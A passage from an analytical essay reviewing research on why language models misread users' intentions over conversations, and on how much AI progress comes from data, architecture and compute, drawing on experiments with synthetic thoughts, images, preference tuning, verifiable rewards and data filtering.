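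Later models have repeated the failure, though not everywhere. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of these tasks. Across eight models, the average fell from 92% for a single message to 55% for a conversation. Three of the newest models did as follows:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 97% → 88% | 96% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
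| Math problems | 95% → 65% | 95% → 77% | 97% → 73% |
| Calling software tools | 95% → 51% | 87% → 41% | 98% → 38% |
| Database queries | 94% → 42% | 94% → 43% | 99% → 42% |

The code results show that models can handle this kind of conversation. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent work on coding assistants may be the reason. The database results look odd, because five very different models all scored 42% or 43%. Part of that decline may come from some feature of the test, such as scoring only the final reply.

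In another test, users considered a change and then decided against it. One user wants four bags, asks about buying two instead, and then decides to stick with four. The correct total is still $300, but models sometimes gave the price of two bags. Rejected suggestions like this lowered average accuracy by a further eight points, and the rejected detail appeared in about 60% of the new errors. These users had said exactly what they wanted, so missing information cannot explain the mistakes.

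*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports relative performance drops of up to about 30% when users revised their requests. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar problem in question answering, whether or not the model could look up documents.

None of these experiments appears to include a human baseline, and the users were simulated. A person who heard only the first line of the snowball problem would probably wait for the rest, but might also lose track of a long series of revisions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions, GPT-5's average score also fell, from 75 on the first question to 59 on the second. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 75% on an opening request to 69% on the second follow-up. Neither result isolates the effect of conversation, because follow-up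 questions may be harder and the automated judge in *ToolTurns* could not see evidence from earlier steps.

Liu and colleagues argue that the cause is missing information. Users compress what they want into a few words, the model falls back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only becomes better at predicting that average user. In their tests, GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%. Its score rose to 72.6% when a "mediator" model rewrote each conversation as one clear request before GPT-5.2 answered it.

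This result counts against their explanation. The mediator was given the same conversation and some general rules learned from a few earlier failures. It had no facts about the task beyond what the user had mentioned, so its success shows that much of what GPT-5.2 needed was already in the conversation. Their argument applies better to real clients, who may never mention what they care about most.

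### Guessing when a question would help

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared how people and models establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both sides of a conversation know they share. Models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns.

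*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) found that models had difficulty telling incomplete programming requests from complete ones. When the models interacted with the user, they obtained useful details and did much better. Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026, and the newer results on split requests don't directly measure how often a model asks for clarification.

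A model may also guess because training rewarded it for guessing. Suppose a client asks for a "modern" bathroom, and there is a 60% chance that she means one without visible handles. A model that builds this version at once satisfies her 60% of the time. A model that asks first could satisfy her nearly every time, at the cost of one extra message. If her satisfaction is worth 1 and the delay costs her c, asking is better whenever

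1 − c > 0.6

so she would prefer the question unless the delay costs her more than 0.4.

Now suppose raters judge only the model's first reply and give no credit for asking a question. Guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0, so training on these ratings would teach the model to guess, even if it could detect that the request had two readings. Liu and colleagues similarly call early guessing a rational response to training for helpfulness, but they did not test this by changing the reward.

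Sometimes a model may just need to be told to look for implied meaning. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that people rated answers as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt included such an instruction. The instruction didn't include anything about what the particular user wanted, so the models could evidently infer more than they did by default.

Asking people what they mean isn't always right. A timid guest might hint that she wants the window closed to avoid making a direct request, and "Do you want me to close the window?" would force her to make one. A good assistant has to judge when a question is welcome, and people rarely write that down.

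### Whether predicting text teaches a model about writers

Inferring what a writer believes and wants would help a model predict text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that models sometimes do this, though only approximately and partially, and that the resulting representation influences what they write, much as intentions influence what a person says.

Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by a single author, without identifying the kind of author. He trained a small network to predict the next statement in 10,000 such articles. An article that begins with statements from the first set is more likely to continue with others from that set, so the network could predict better by working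 out which kind of author was writing.

The network in Andreas's experiment learned to distinguish between types of author. A simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal representation with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting representation to the average for the first type, the network wrote articles consistent with that type's beliefs 89% of the time.

Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its internal numbers predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favorable, and changing that number made the network write praise or complaints. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions that people often get wrong. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained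 conspiracy theories.

These experiments show that models can represent some features of a writer without labels. But you can usually tell from a review's words whether it is favorable. Andreas describes his evidence as "narrow slices" of belief and intention, and he proposes adding at least a few documents that record what their writers believed and wanted.

The tests of implied meaning partly support him. Hu and colleagues point out that writers rarely explain an indirect request but may describe what happened next, such as someone closing a window after hearing "It's cold in here." A model that learned from enough such passages would choose the right answers, as Gemini does. Hu and colleagues also note that a model could succeed more simply, by linking the remark to the window without representing anyone's wishes.

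The low scores of models that had only been pretrained seem to be evidence against Andreas's account, in which the learning happens during pretraining. He could reply that such a model imitates many kinds of writers, including careless ones, and that instruction tuning selects a cooperative writer from among them. The Cohere comparison is consistent with that reply but does not confirm it.

Andreas's account may also explain why models get lost in conversation. If a model predicts what the writer of the previous replies would say next, and those replies already rely on a wrong assumption, the most consistent continuation is to keep it. The model would then be tracking the beliefs of the mistaken assistant instead of the user's. This would fit GPT-4o's better results when a new conversation began with the same list of details, since there were no earlier mistakes to stay consistent with.

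## What happens when the missing information is added to training

Andreas suggested giving models some documents that record what their writers believed and wanted. Supplying missing information like this and measuring the improvement is the most direct test of the missing-data view. The comparison is fair only if the models trained with and without the information get about the same amount of training, because added information usually comes as added text, which takes more compute.

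### Thoughts written by a model

A published proof often skips the working that took its author from one line to the next. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text X as the compressed result of hidden thoughts Z. They suggest that people learn a lot from a short text because they reconstruct these thoughts as they read, so they trained a model on reconstructed thoughts as well as on the text:

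1. A program cuts each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reads a chunk and the text before it, and writes down the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to the chunk.
3. A coin flip decides the order. If the thoughts come before the chunk, the model learns to think and then write. If they come after it, the model learns to infer thoughts from text.
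4. The model trains on the combined text by ordinary next-token prediction.

For example, one author wrote that a statistical method won't work unless the data are centered first. GPT-4o-mini inserted a thought explaining that off-center data distort the variances the method compares.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. Every version had a budget of eight billion training tokens. For all but one, the researchers used only 480 million different tokens of mathematical web text, either repeating them or adding text that GPT-4o-mini derived from them. The scores are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

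| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Eight billion tokens of fresh text | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The original text with thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Training on thoughts about a small collection of text helped more than training on nearly 17 times as much real text, but one control makes the reason less clear. A model trained on the thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks of text still scored 22.4 on MATH, though its GSM8K score fell to 20.2. For the competition problems in MATH, most of the benefit probably came from reading more worked mathematics, regardless of which text it belonged to.

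GPT-4o-mini had only the text from which to infer each author's thinking, so the thoughts it generated can't contain more information about what the author had in mind than the text did. A model could annotate every "Slab!" in a transcript with "he wants a slab", but the annotation would be wrong whenever the builder was shouting a warning. The generated thoughts did include some mathematical knowledge that TinyLlama lacked, but it came from GPT-4o-mini's other training data.

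To reduce this outside help, Ruan and colleagues had the small model write its own thoughts. They first trained it on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk of a larger collection, it then wrote four candidate thoughts, and a program picked one with a probability proportional to

w = p(Z,X) / q(Z|X)

Here p(Z,X) is the probability that the model would produce the thought and then the chunk, and q(Z|X) is the probability that it would produce the thought after reading the chunk. Suppose thought A has p = 0.02 and q = 0.2, while thought B has p = 0.03 and q = 0.1. (Real values are far smaller.) The weights, p/q, are 0.1 and 0.3, so the program would pick B three times as often as A. The weighting favors simple thoughts that make the text easy to predict.

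The researchers retrained the original model on the chosen thoughts, used the retrained model to write better ones, and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds and beat those of a model trained on the original text with the same amount of compute. Sampling more thoughts per chunk also helped. After the initial training on GPT-4o-mini's output, the improvement all came from computation on existing text.

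*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how computation can teach a model something even though it adds no information in the usual sense. Standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of a text at once. Finzi and colleagues instead look for the model that, within a fixed limit on computation, gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The length of the model's own description is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure a limited learner can extract. For example, restoring ten skipped lines of algebra adds nothing new for an unlimited observer, but a small model may need those lines to learn the method.

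Later experiments support this account. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. Adding machine-written thoughts raised the average on five tests from 26.2 to 43.9, although the model with thoughts saw only about a third as many real documents. The researchers prompted for the thoughts of an expert analyzing the text, so the added thoughts were meant to be a reader's rather than the author's. In a separate test on a smaller model, thoughts written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked better than those written by a seven-billion-parameter one on six of eight benchmarks, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes only from a stronger model's knowledge.

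*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a small model predicted real web text. With 32 machine-written paraphrases of each document, the model did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real data. Joining the paraphrases of each document into one long document raised this to 1.64 times, and inserting reasoning between its parts raised it to 1.80. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on the inserted reasoning. A larger model gained more from the same synthetic text, which also suggests that it wasn't only copying a better model.

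People's real thoughts are different from the ones models invent for them. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI models about tasks of their own and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One person who asked for help preparing for a trip noted that she was anxious about traveling abroad. She thought the standard checklist she got back was generic and didn't address the conference she was going to, but her next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to guess such thoughts from the conversation, their guesses averaged 2.9 out of 5 for reasons and 2.5 for reactions, where 3 means partial overlap.

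In psychology, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used AI to search for models of how people make risky choices. When the search included transcripts of people thinking aloud, the resulting models predicted new choices better than models based on choices alone. For 69% of participants, they also had a different kind of structure, so records of people's thoughts can settle questions that behavior leaves open.

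The gains from invented thoughts favor the compute view, because computation made existing text easier to learn from. They also give some support to the view that the learning method is at fault, since plain next-token prediction had left much of the text's value unused. They offer little support for the missing-data view, because nobody had supplied an author's actual thoughts.

### Images, video and sound

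Harnad thought that word learning has to start with the senses, so images are a natural addition to training. Their effect is hard to test fairly because images on the web come with text, so a model that trains on both also gets extra language. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, solved this by training pairs of models on identical text. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blank padding of the same length. They trained one pair at each of six sizes, from 71 million to three billion parameters in use per token.

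The images made almost no difference to the models' general language performance. At equal size and compute, the loss on ordinary text differed by at most 0.13%, and average scores on 15 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding were close. Images did help the models predict text that accompanied a picture. Without images, the loss on such text was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The relative benefit grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.26, so ten times the compute multiplied it by about 1.8.

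Wu and colleagues also asked the models questions about space, using only words. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.3% and the model trained without them scored 39.9%. The advantage was most consistent for finding objects, following routes and planning how to restack blocks. In the block task, the model trained with images succeeded 27.6% of the time and the other 21.0%, although more of the first model's failed plans broke a rule, for instance by picking up a block with another on top of it.

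So images can teach a model something it later uses in text. But model size had a much larger effect. Among the models trained without images, the score on spatial questions rose from 15.1% for the smallest to 39.9% for the largest. The benefit of images also varied between sizes and was only about 1.2 percentage points for two of the intermediate ones, so a single pair of models is weak evidence for the exact figure of four points.

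Adding text to training seems to help vision more than adding visual data helps language. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that visual data had little effect on text performance, while adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Every measure of visual understanding improved as text was added. But the model with the most text trained on five times as many tokens as the model with none, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the text and how much from the extra compute.

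Sometimes text leaves out information that was on the page. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training models on scientific documents, either as page images or as text extracted from the same pages. Models trained on the page images reasoned better about science, even on questions without pictures, and pages with a lot of visual structure helped most. A formula or table can lose its layout when a program converts it to text. The data missing in this case was part of the document's form, not its author's intention.

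Sound is a more promising source of information about intention, since Yadavalli and colleagues found that tone of voice conveys much more about sarcasm than a transcript does. But they measured how much a recording reveals about a single sentence, and did not test whether training on recordings makes a model better at understanding written requests. Training on video has helped models control robots, as V-JEPA 2 showed, but controlling a robot is also a different skill from working out what a client wants.

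The image experiments support the compute view for language in general, because larger models improved a great deal without pictures. They support the data view for spatial skills and for documents whose layout matters, because what helped there was a different kind of data, which the same architecture could use.

### What experts write and what people prefer

Labs deliberately add information about what people want during post-training. An experienced bathroom designer might write an answer to a client's brief, choose the better of two answers, or list the points that a good answer must cover so that another model can grade attempts. Written answers enter training as text to predict. For choices, labs usually train a reward model that gives each answer a score r, fitted so that

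P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each choice provides at most one bit of information about what the rater wants, but the reward model can use what it learns to score answers that nobody has rated.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how effective adding the missing information to training can be. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. People then preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on this data to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Nearly all the examples were in English and few involved code, but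 the tuned models also became better at following instructions about code and, sometimes, in other languages.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested this kind of transfer more strictly in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and kept whole types of task out of training. Training on the rest improved their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, on the excluded types, but made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at them.

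A few examples can be enough if the model is already strong. In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The model could hold a conversation even though none of the examples was one. Adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. They concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

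Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how much the effect of demonstrations depends on earlier training. After pretraining, they gave both models the same 350,000 worked solutions, written by another AI model. The model pretrained on ordinary text then scored 1.0% on a hard mathematics contest, while the one pretrained with thoughts scored 35.2%.

Jin and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to supplying what the missing-data view asks for. They found replies that users had privately disliked and had a model rewrite each one using the user's recorded thought. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites. For comparison, they did the same using only complaints that users had made openly in their next message. On Arena-Hard, a general test of following instructions, the results were:

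| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.6% |
| Rewrites based on messages in WildChat, an older collection | 41.8% |
| Rewrites based on messages in *ThoughtTrace* | 44.0% |
| Rewrites based on private thoughts in *ThoughtTrace* | 47.9% |

Adding users' private thoughts to training helped, but most of the improvement came from messages that any chatbot company could collect. The thoughts revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages 450, so some of the extra gain may come from having more examples rather than better ones. The additional examples are still a benefit of recording thoughts, because users had not voiced those complaints. The experiment did not test whether the tuned model understood the original users better.

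Experts' judgments are also limited because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton (2025) call "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. For example, an expert can say that a cake recipe looks good but cannot report how the cake tastes without eating it. Silver and Sutton argue that a model cannot discover a better strategy through such ratings if the raters fail to appreciate it.

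Of the four kinds of added information, demonstrations and preferences best support the missing-data view. A small amount of information about what people want changed models' behavior more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But it was enough only because pretraining had already taught the models most of what they needed, and it worked best in large models. The architecture stayed the same, so these results give no reason to think it was the obstacle.

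### Feedback from the world

A model that runs a program sees whether the program works, and nobody has to write down the right answer. DeepSeek used this kind of feedback for the model that Daya Guo and colleagues described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a checker gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

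advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the model has to start with some chance of success.

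One version, R1-Zero, received no demonstrations at this stage. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its written reasoning was difficult to read and switched between languages. The checker rewarded correct answers but not readable reasoning, so for the released model DeepSeek added some readable examples and a reward for sticking to one language.

Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton expect experience of this kind to become the main source of training data. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people. It generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton argue that human data are running out in important fields and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They want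 four changes:

- Agents should learn over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They should act through software, sensors and instruments as well as through dialogue.
- Their rewards should come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a new material.
- They should plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and may reason in ways that do not imitate human thought.

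They believe current technology is a good enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. They therefore propose combining all three remedies by collecting a new kind of data, using a lot of compute to generate it, and changing how systems learn.

Games show how much a system can learn this way. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Finzi and colleagues use it as an example of knowledge that comes from computation, since the rules are short and the trained network is large. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents did not move from games with fixed rewards to open-ended problems. Training on human text gave later systems the breadth these agents lacked.

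A checker also provides no direct information about what anyone meant. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that sorts her customers. She wants them sorted by last purchase, but the checker tests for alphabetical order. A model trained with this checker will learn to sort by name, and more training will make it do so more reliably. The checker reflects what whoever wrote it intended, so it helps the owner only if that person understood her.

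Silver and Sutton have a partial answer. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user could later say how satisfied she is, and the network would adjust the reward. This would be better than relying on experts who never see the results. But fitness could mean losing weight or being able to climb the stairs without pain, so the first reward would be a guess. Her satisfaction is also a human judgment, though she makes it after living with the consequences.

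Models have now proved famous conjectures without any special record of what mathematicians intended. This is strong evidence against the version of the missing-meaning argument that says high-level reasoning requires such a record. But a formal theorem fixes exactly what counts as a proof, so H(M|U), the uncertainty about what is wanted, is close to zero. The great gains in mathematics and programming therefore reveal little about tasks where the request leaves important things open.

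Missing information about people's intentions could explain why models do worse on judgment-heavy work, but so could lack of practice, because tasks with vague goals are also hard to check. On the Remote Labor Index, models also failed at some jobs with fairly clear goals, such as transcribing a recording or designing a ring with prongs that a jeweller could make. Those failures look like a shortage of skill or suitable practice. Missing information about what someone wanted is a more likely explanation for Mollick's joyless literature course.

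The success of learning from consequences on tasks with clear goals supports the compute view, because a checker lets labs turn computation into useful training data. It also supports Sutton's criticism of relying on imitation, since the models improved by trying things and seeing the results. The missing-data view remains plausible for vague requests, where the most useful consequences to learn from would be the reactions of the people who made the requests.

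## Experiments that separate data from model design and compute

Adding information to training can improve a model, but that doesn't show how much of AI's progress so far came from data. Beren Millidge, writing from experience in the field, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that researchers often credit better algorithms with gains that came from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model that does far better than Meta's older Llama 2 with almost the same architecture and training setup. He compares Qwen3 to a child coached for an exam since birth, and Llama 2 to one who takes it with no schooling. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about old forum posts and spam, which models aren't tested on.

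The comparison can't prove his point, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2. To find the cause of an improvement, researchers have to change one thing at a time.

### Why released models are poor evidence

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. If C is a model's capability and T its training compute, they assume

C = A × T

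and calculate the quality of the algorithms, A, as C/T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that economists estimate technological progress in a similar way. It then considers an extreme case in which this method fails:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A stays at 100. With T = 10, capability is 100 and C/T is 10. With T = 100, capability is 10,000 and C/T is 100. Someone using the first formula would treat C/T as a measure of the algorithms and report a tenfold improvement, even though A hadn't changed.

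Labs also decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs' choices can make such estimates far too high or too low. For example, a lab with unusually good methods might build the leading model with little text. Researchers would then underestimate the benefit of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In one of Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 93% when labs with better methods tended to use less data and 16.5% when they tended to use more. Whitfill's rough comparison with controlled experiments suggested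 that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

Comparing pairs of models can give absurd estimates of efficiency gains. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that capability at a fixed compute budget rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, depending on the models compared.

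### A grid of recipes and datasets

Millidge suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each of those years, with the same compute every time. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets matter more than the recipes. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment, with one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025.

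The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, which has a better optimizer and better methods for representing word order and stabilizing training. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers started with a far larger scrape of the web and trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

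For each combination they tested, Patel and Han

1. set a compute budget between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations,
2. trained models of several sizes within that budget and used the loss on unseen text from the same dataset to find the best balance between size and data, and
3. scored the best-balanced model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

They couldn't rank the datasets by loss, because each model has an advantage on the kind of text it trained on.

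These scores can be converted into compute multipliers. Suppose a model trained on the old dataset scores 40% with 10^19 operations, and models trained on the new dataset score 35% with 10^17.5 operations and 45% with 10^18. A straight line between the two new-dataset points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, reaches 40% at 10^17.75 operations. Training on the old dataset therefore takes 10^19/10^17.75, or about 18, times as much compute to reach the same score, and this ratio is the multiplier. If the two curves have different slopes, the multiplier depends on the score chosen.

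In the real experiment at 10¹⁹ operations, moving from 2019 to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0, while moving from 2019 to 2025 recipes gave 3.7, so Millidge would have won his bet at this scale.

But newer data was not always better. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including medical papers, court opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks are written in ordinary English web prose, so patents don't help much. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test about patents.

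### Whether the gains multiply

Patel and Han concluded that improvements in data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The formula explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes random noise as well as any interaction between recipe and data.

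The two improvements overlap considerably when measured in compute. If their gains were independent by this measure too, changing both should give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Even the top of their range, 1.65 times a year, gives only about 20.

Both results can be true. Gaining one point on a benchmark may take little compute where the curve is steep and a lot where it is flat, so effects that add when measured in points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The two calculations also used different budgets, and each of the grid's 49 cells comes from a single training run.

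The overlap affects how much credit data deserves. If Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 starting point, the division depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|
| New data, then new recipe | 12× | about 1.25× |
| New recipe, then new data | about 4× | 3.7× |

Data has the larger effect in both cases, but only slightly larger in the second. The experiment supports the claim that data mattered more than recipes, but the reported figure of 3.24 times as much is less certain than it looks.

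### Designs that pay off with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), found a much larger role for architecture. It compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the design that transformers began to replace in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The study trained all the models on the same collection of web text, so differences in data couldn't affect the result.

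For each design, they fitted a curve that relates loss L to compute C:

L − 1.9 = k / C^α

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, and k is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The compute multiplier therefore grows as C^0.28, and almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute goes up tenfold.

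The measured multiplier was 7.9 at a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, and 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to the compute researchers used in 2017 gives a multiplier of about 77.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the improvements they considered. Two changes made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and the Chinchilla paper's correction of the balance between model size and data. Most other improvements each saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. At the small scale of the experiments, multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7 times, but models that combined all the improvements gained only 7.9 times.

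The measured difference in slope is good evidence that some designs benefit more from compute than others. The total is much less certain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objected that the study's first version, which put the total above 20,000 at 10²³ operations, extended its curves across five orders of magnitude. In the revised version, the total would be 485 if the difference between the slopes were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger, even with curves that still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. LSTMs may also have been tuned less carefully than transformers, which researchers have spent years learning to scale.

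These results conflict less with those of Patel and Han than they appear to. Patel and Han's grid starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and they balanced model size and data in every run. Their experiment therefore leaves out both of the changes that account for most of the MIT estimate. The design changes it does test are refinements to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues also found to be worth little.

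Whether a study finds any progress can depend on which older model it uses as the starting point. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute a transformer needs at any scale. Under this assumption, a series of such models with growing compute improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to ordinary transformers, because the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions the assumption, citing studies that put the advantage at seven times with 10²² operations, or 20 times with 10²⁰, and found that it grows with scale.

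The transformer is good evidence that architecture matters, since this one design helped more than all later refinements combined. It also supports the compute view, because most of that benefit appeared only when labs trained much larger models. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole gain was about 20-fold.

### How loss carries over to other tasks

The MIT team measured loss, while Patel and Han measured success on tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied the link between the two in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 saved models from different stages of training. They compared each model's loss on general web text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

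Across saved models from the same training setup, benchmark scores rose along a smooth, predictable curve as the models got better at predicting web text. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot, changing the tokenizer moved it a little, and changing the model's size or the optimizer settings had almost no effect.

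Replacing the architecture also made little difference. The researchers compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a compressed summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. When trained on the same data to the same loss, the two models did about equally well on the benchmarks.

Architecture can determine how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, and data determines how well a model with that loss performs on a particular task. This helps explain why a study of loss on one fixed dataset attributes most of the gains to architecture, while a study of benchmark scores attributes more to data.

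This result is also evidence against the idea that a different architecture would gain more understanding from the same text. But Llama and Mamba both learn by predicting the next token, and the benchmarks were standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The result therefore provides little evidence about proposals like LeCun's, which change what a model learns to predict, or about systems that keep learning after training.

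### Whether better data helps large models as much

Estimates put GPT-6 Astra's training compute at more than 90 million times the largest budget in Patel and Han's grid. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text and ignore the rest.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) supports this suspicion. The researchers ranked web pages by how closely they resembled practice questions from benchmarks, and trained more than 500 models. To match the performance of models trained on the selected pages, models needed 4.7 times as much compute when trained on unfiltered text and 2.1 times as much when trained on a well-known filtered dataset. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at a training budget of 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. *Scaling Laws for Data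 Filtering* (2024) had found something similar for models that learn from captioned images, where filtering helped at small compute budgets and hurt at large ones.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps as compute increases. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it if they trained for long enough. A strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it many times, and the rejected pages still contain something to learn.

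Even adding documents with their words in random order usually improved the larger models, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a scrambled page.

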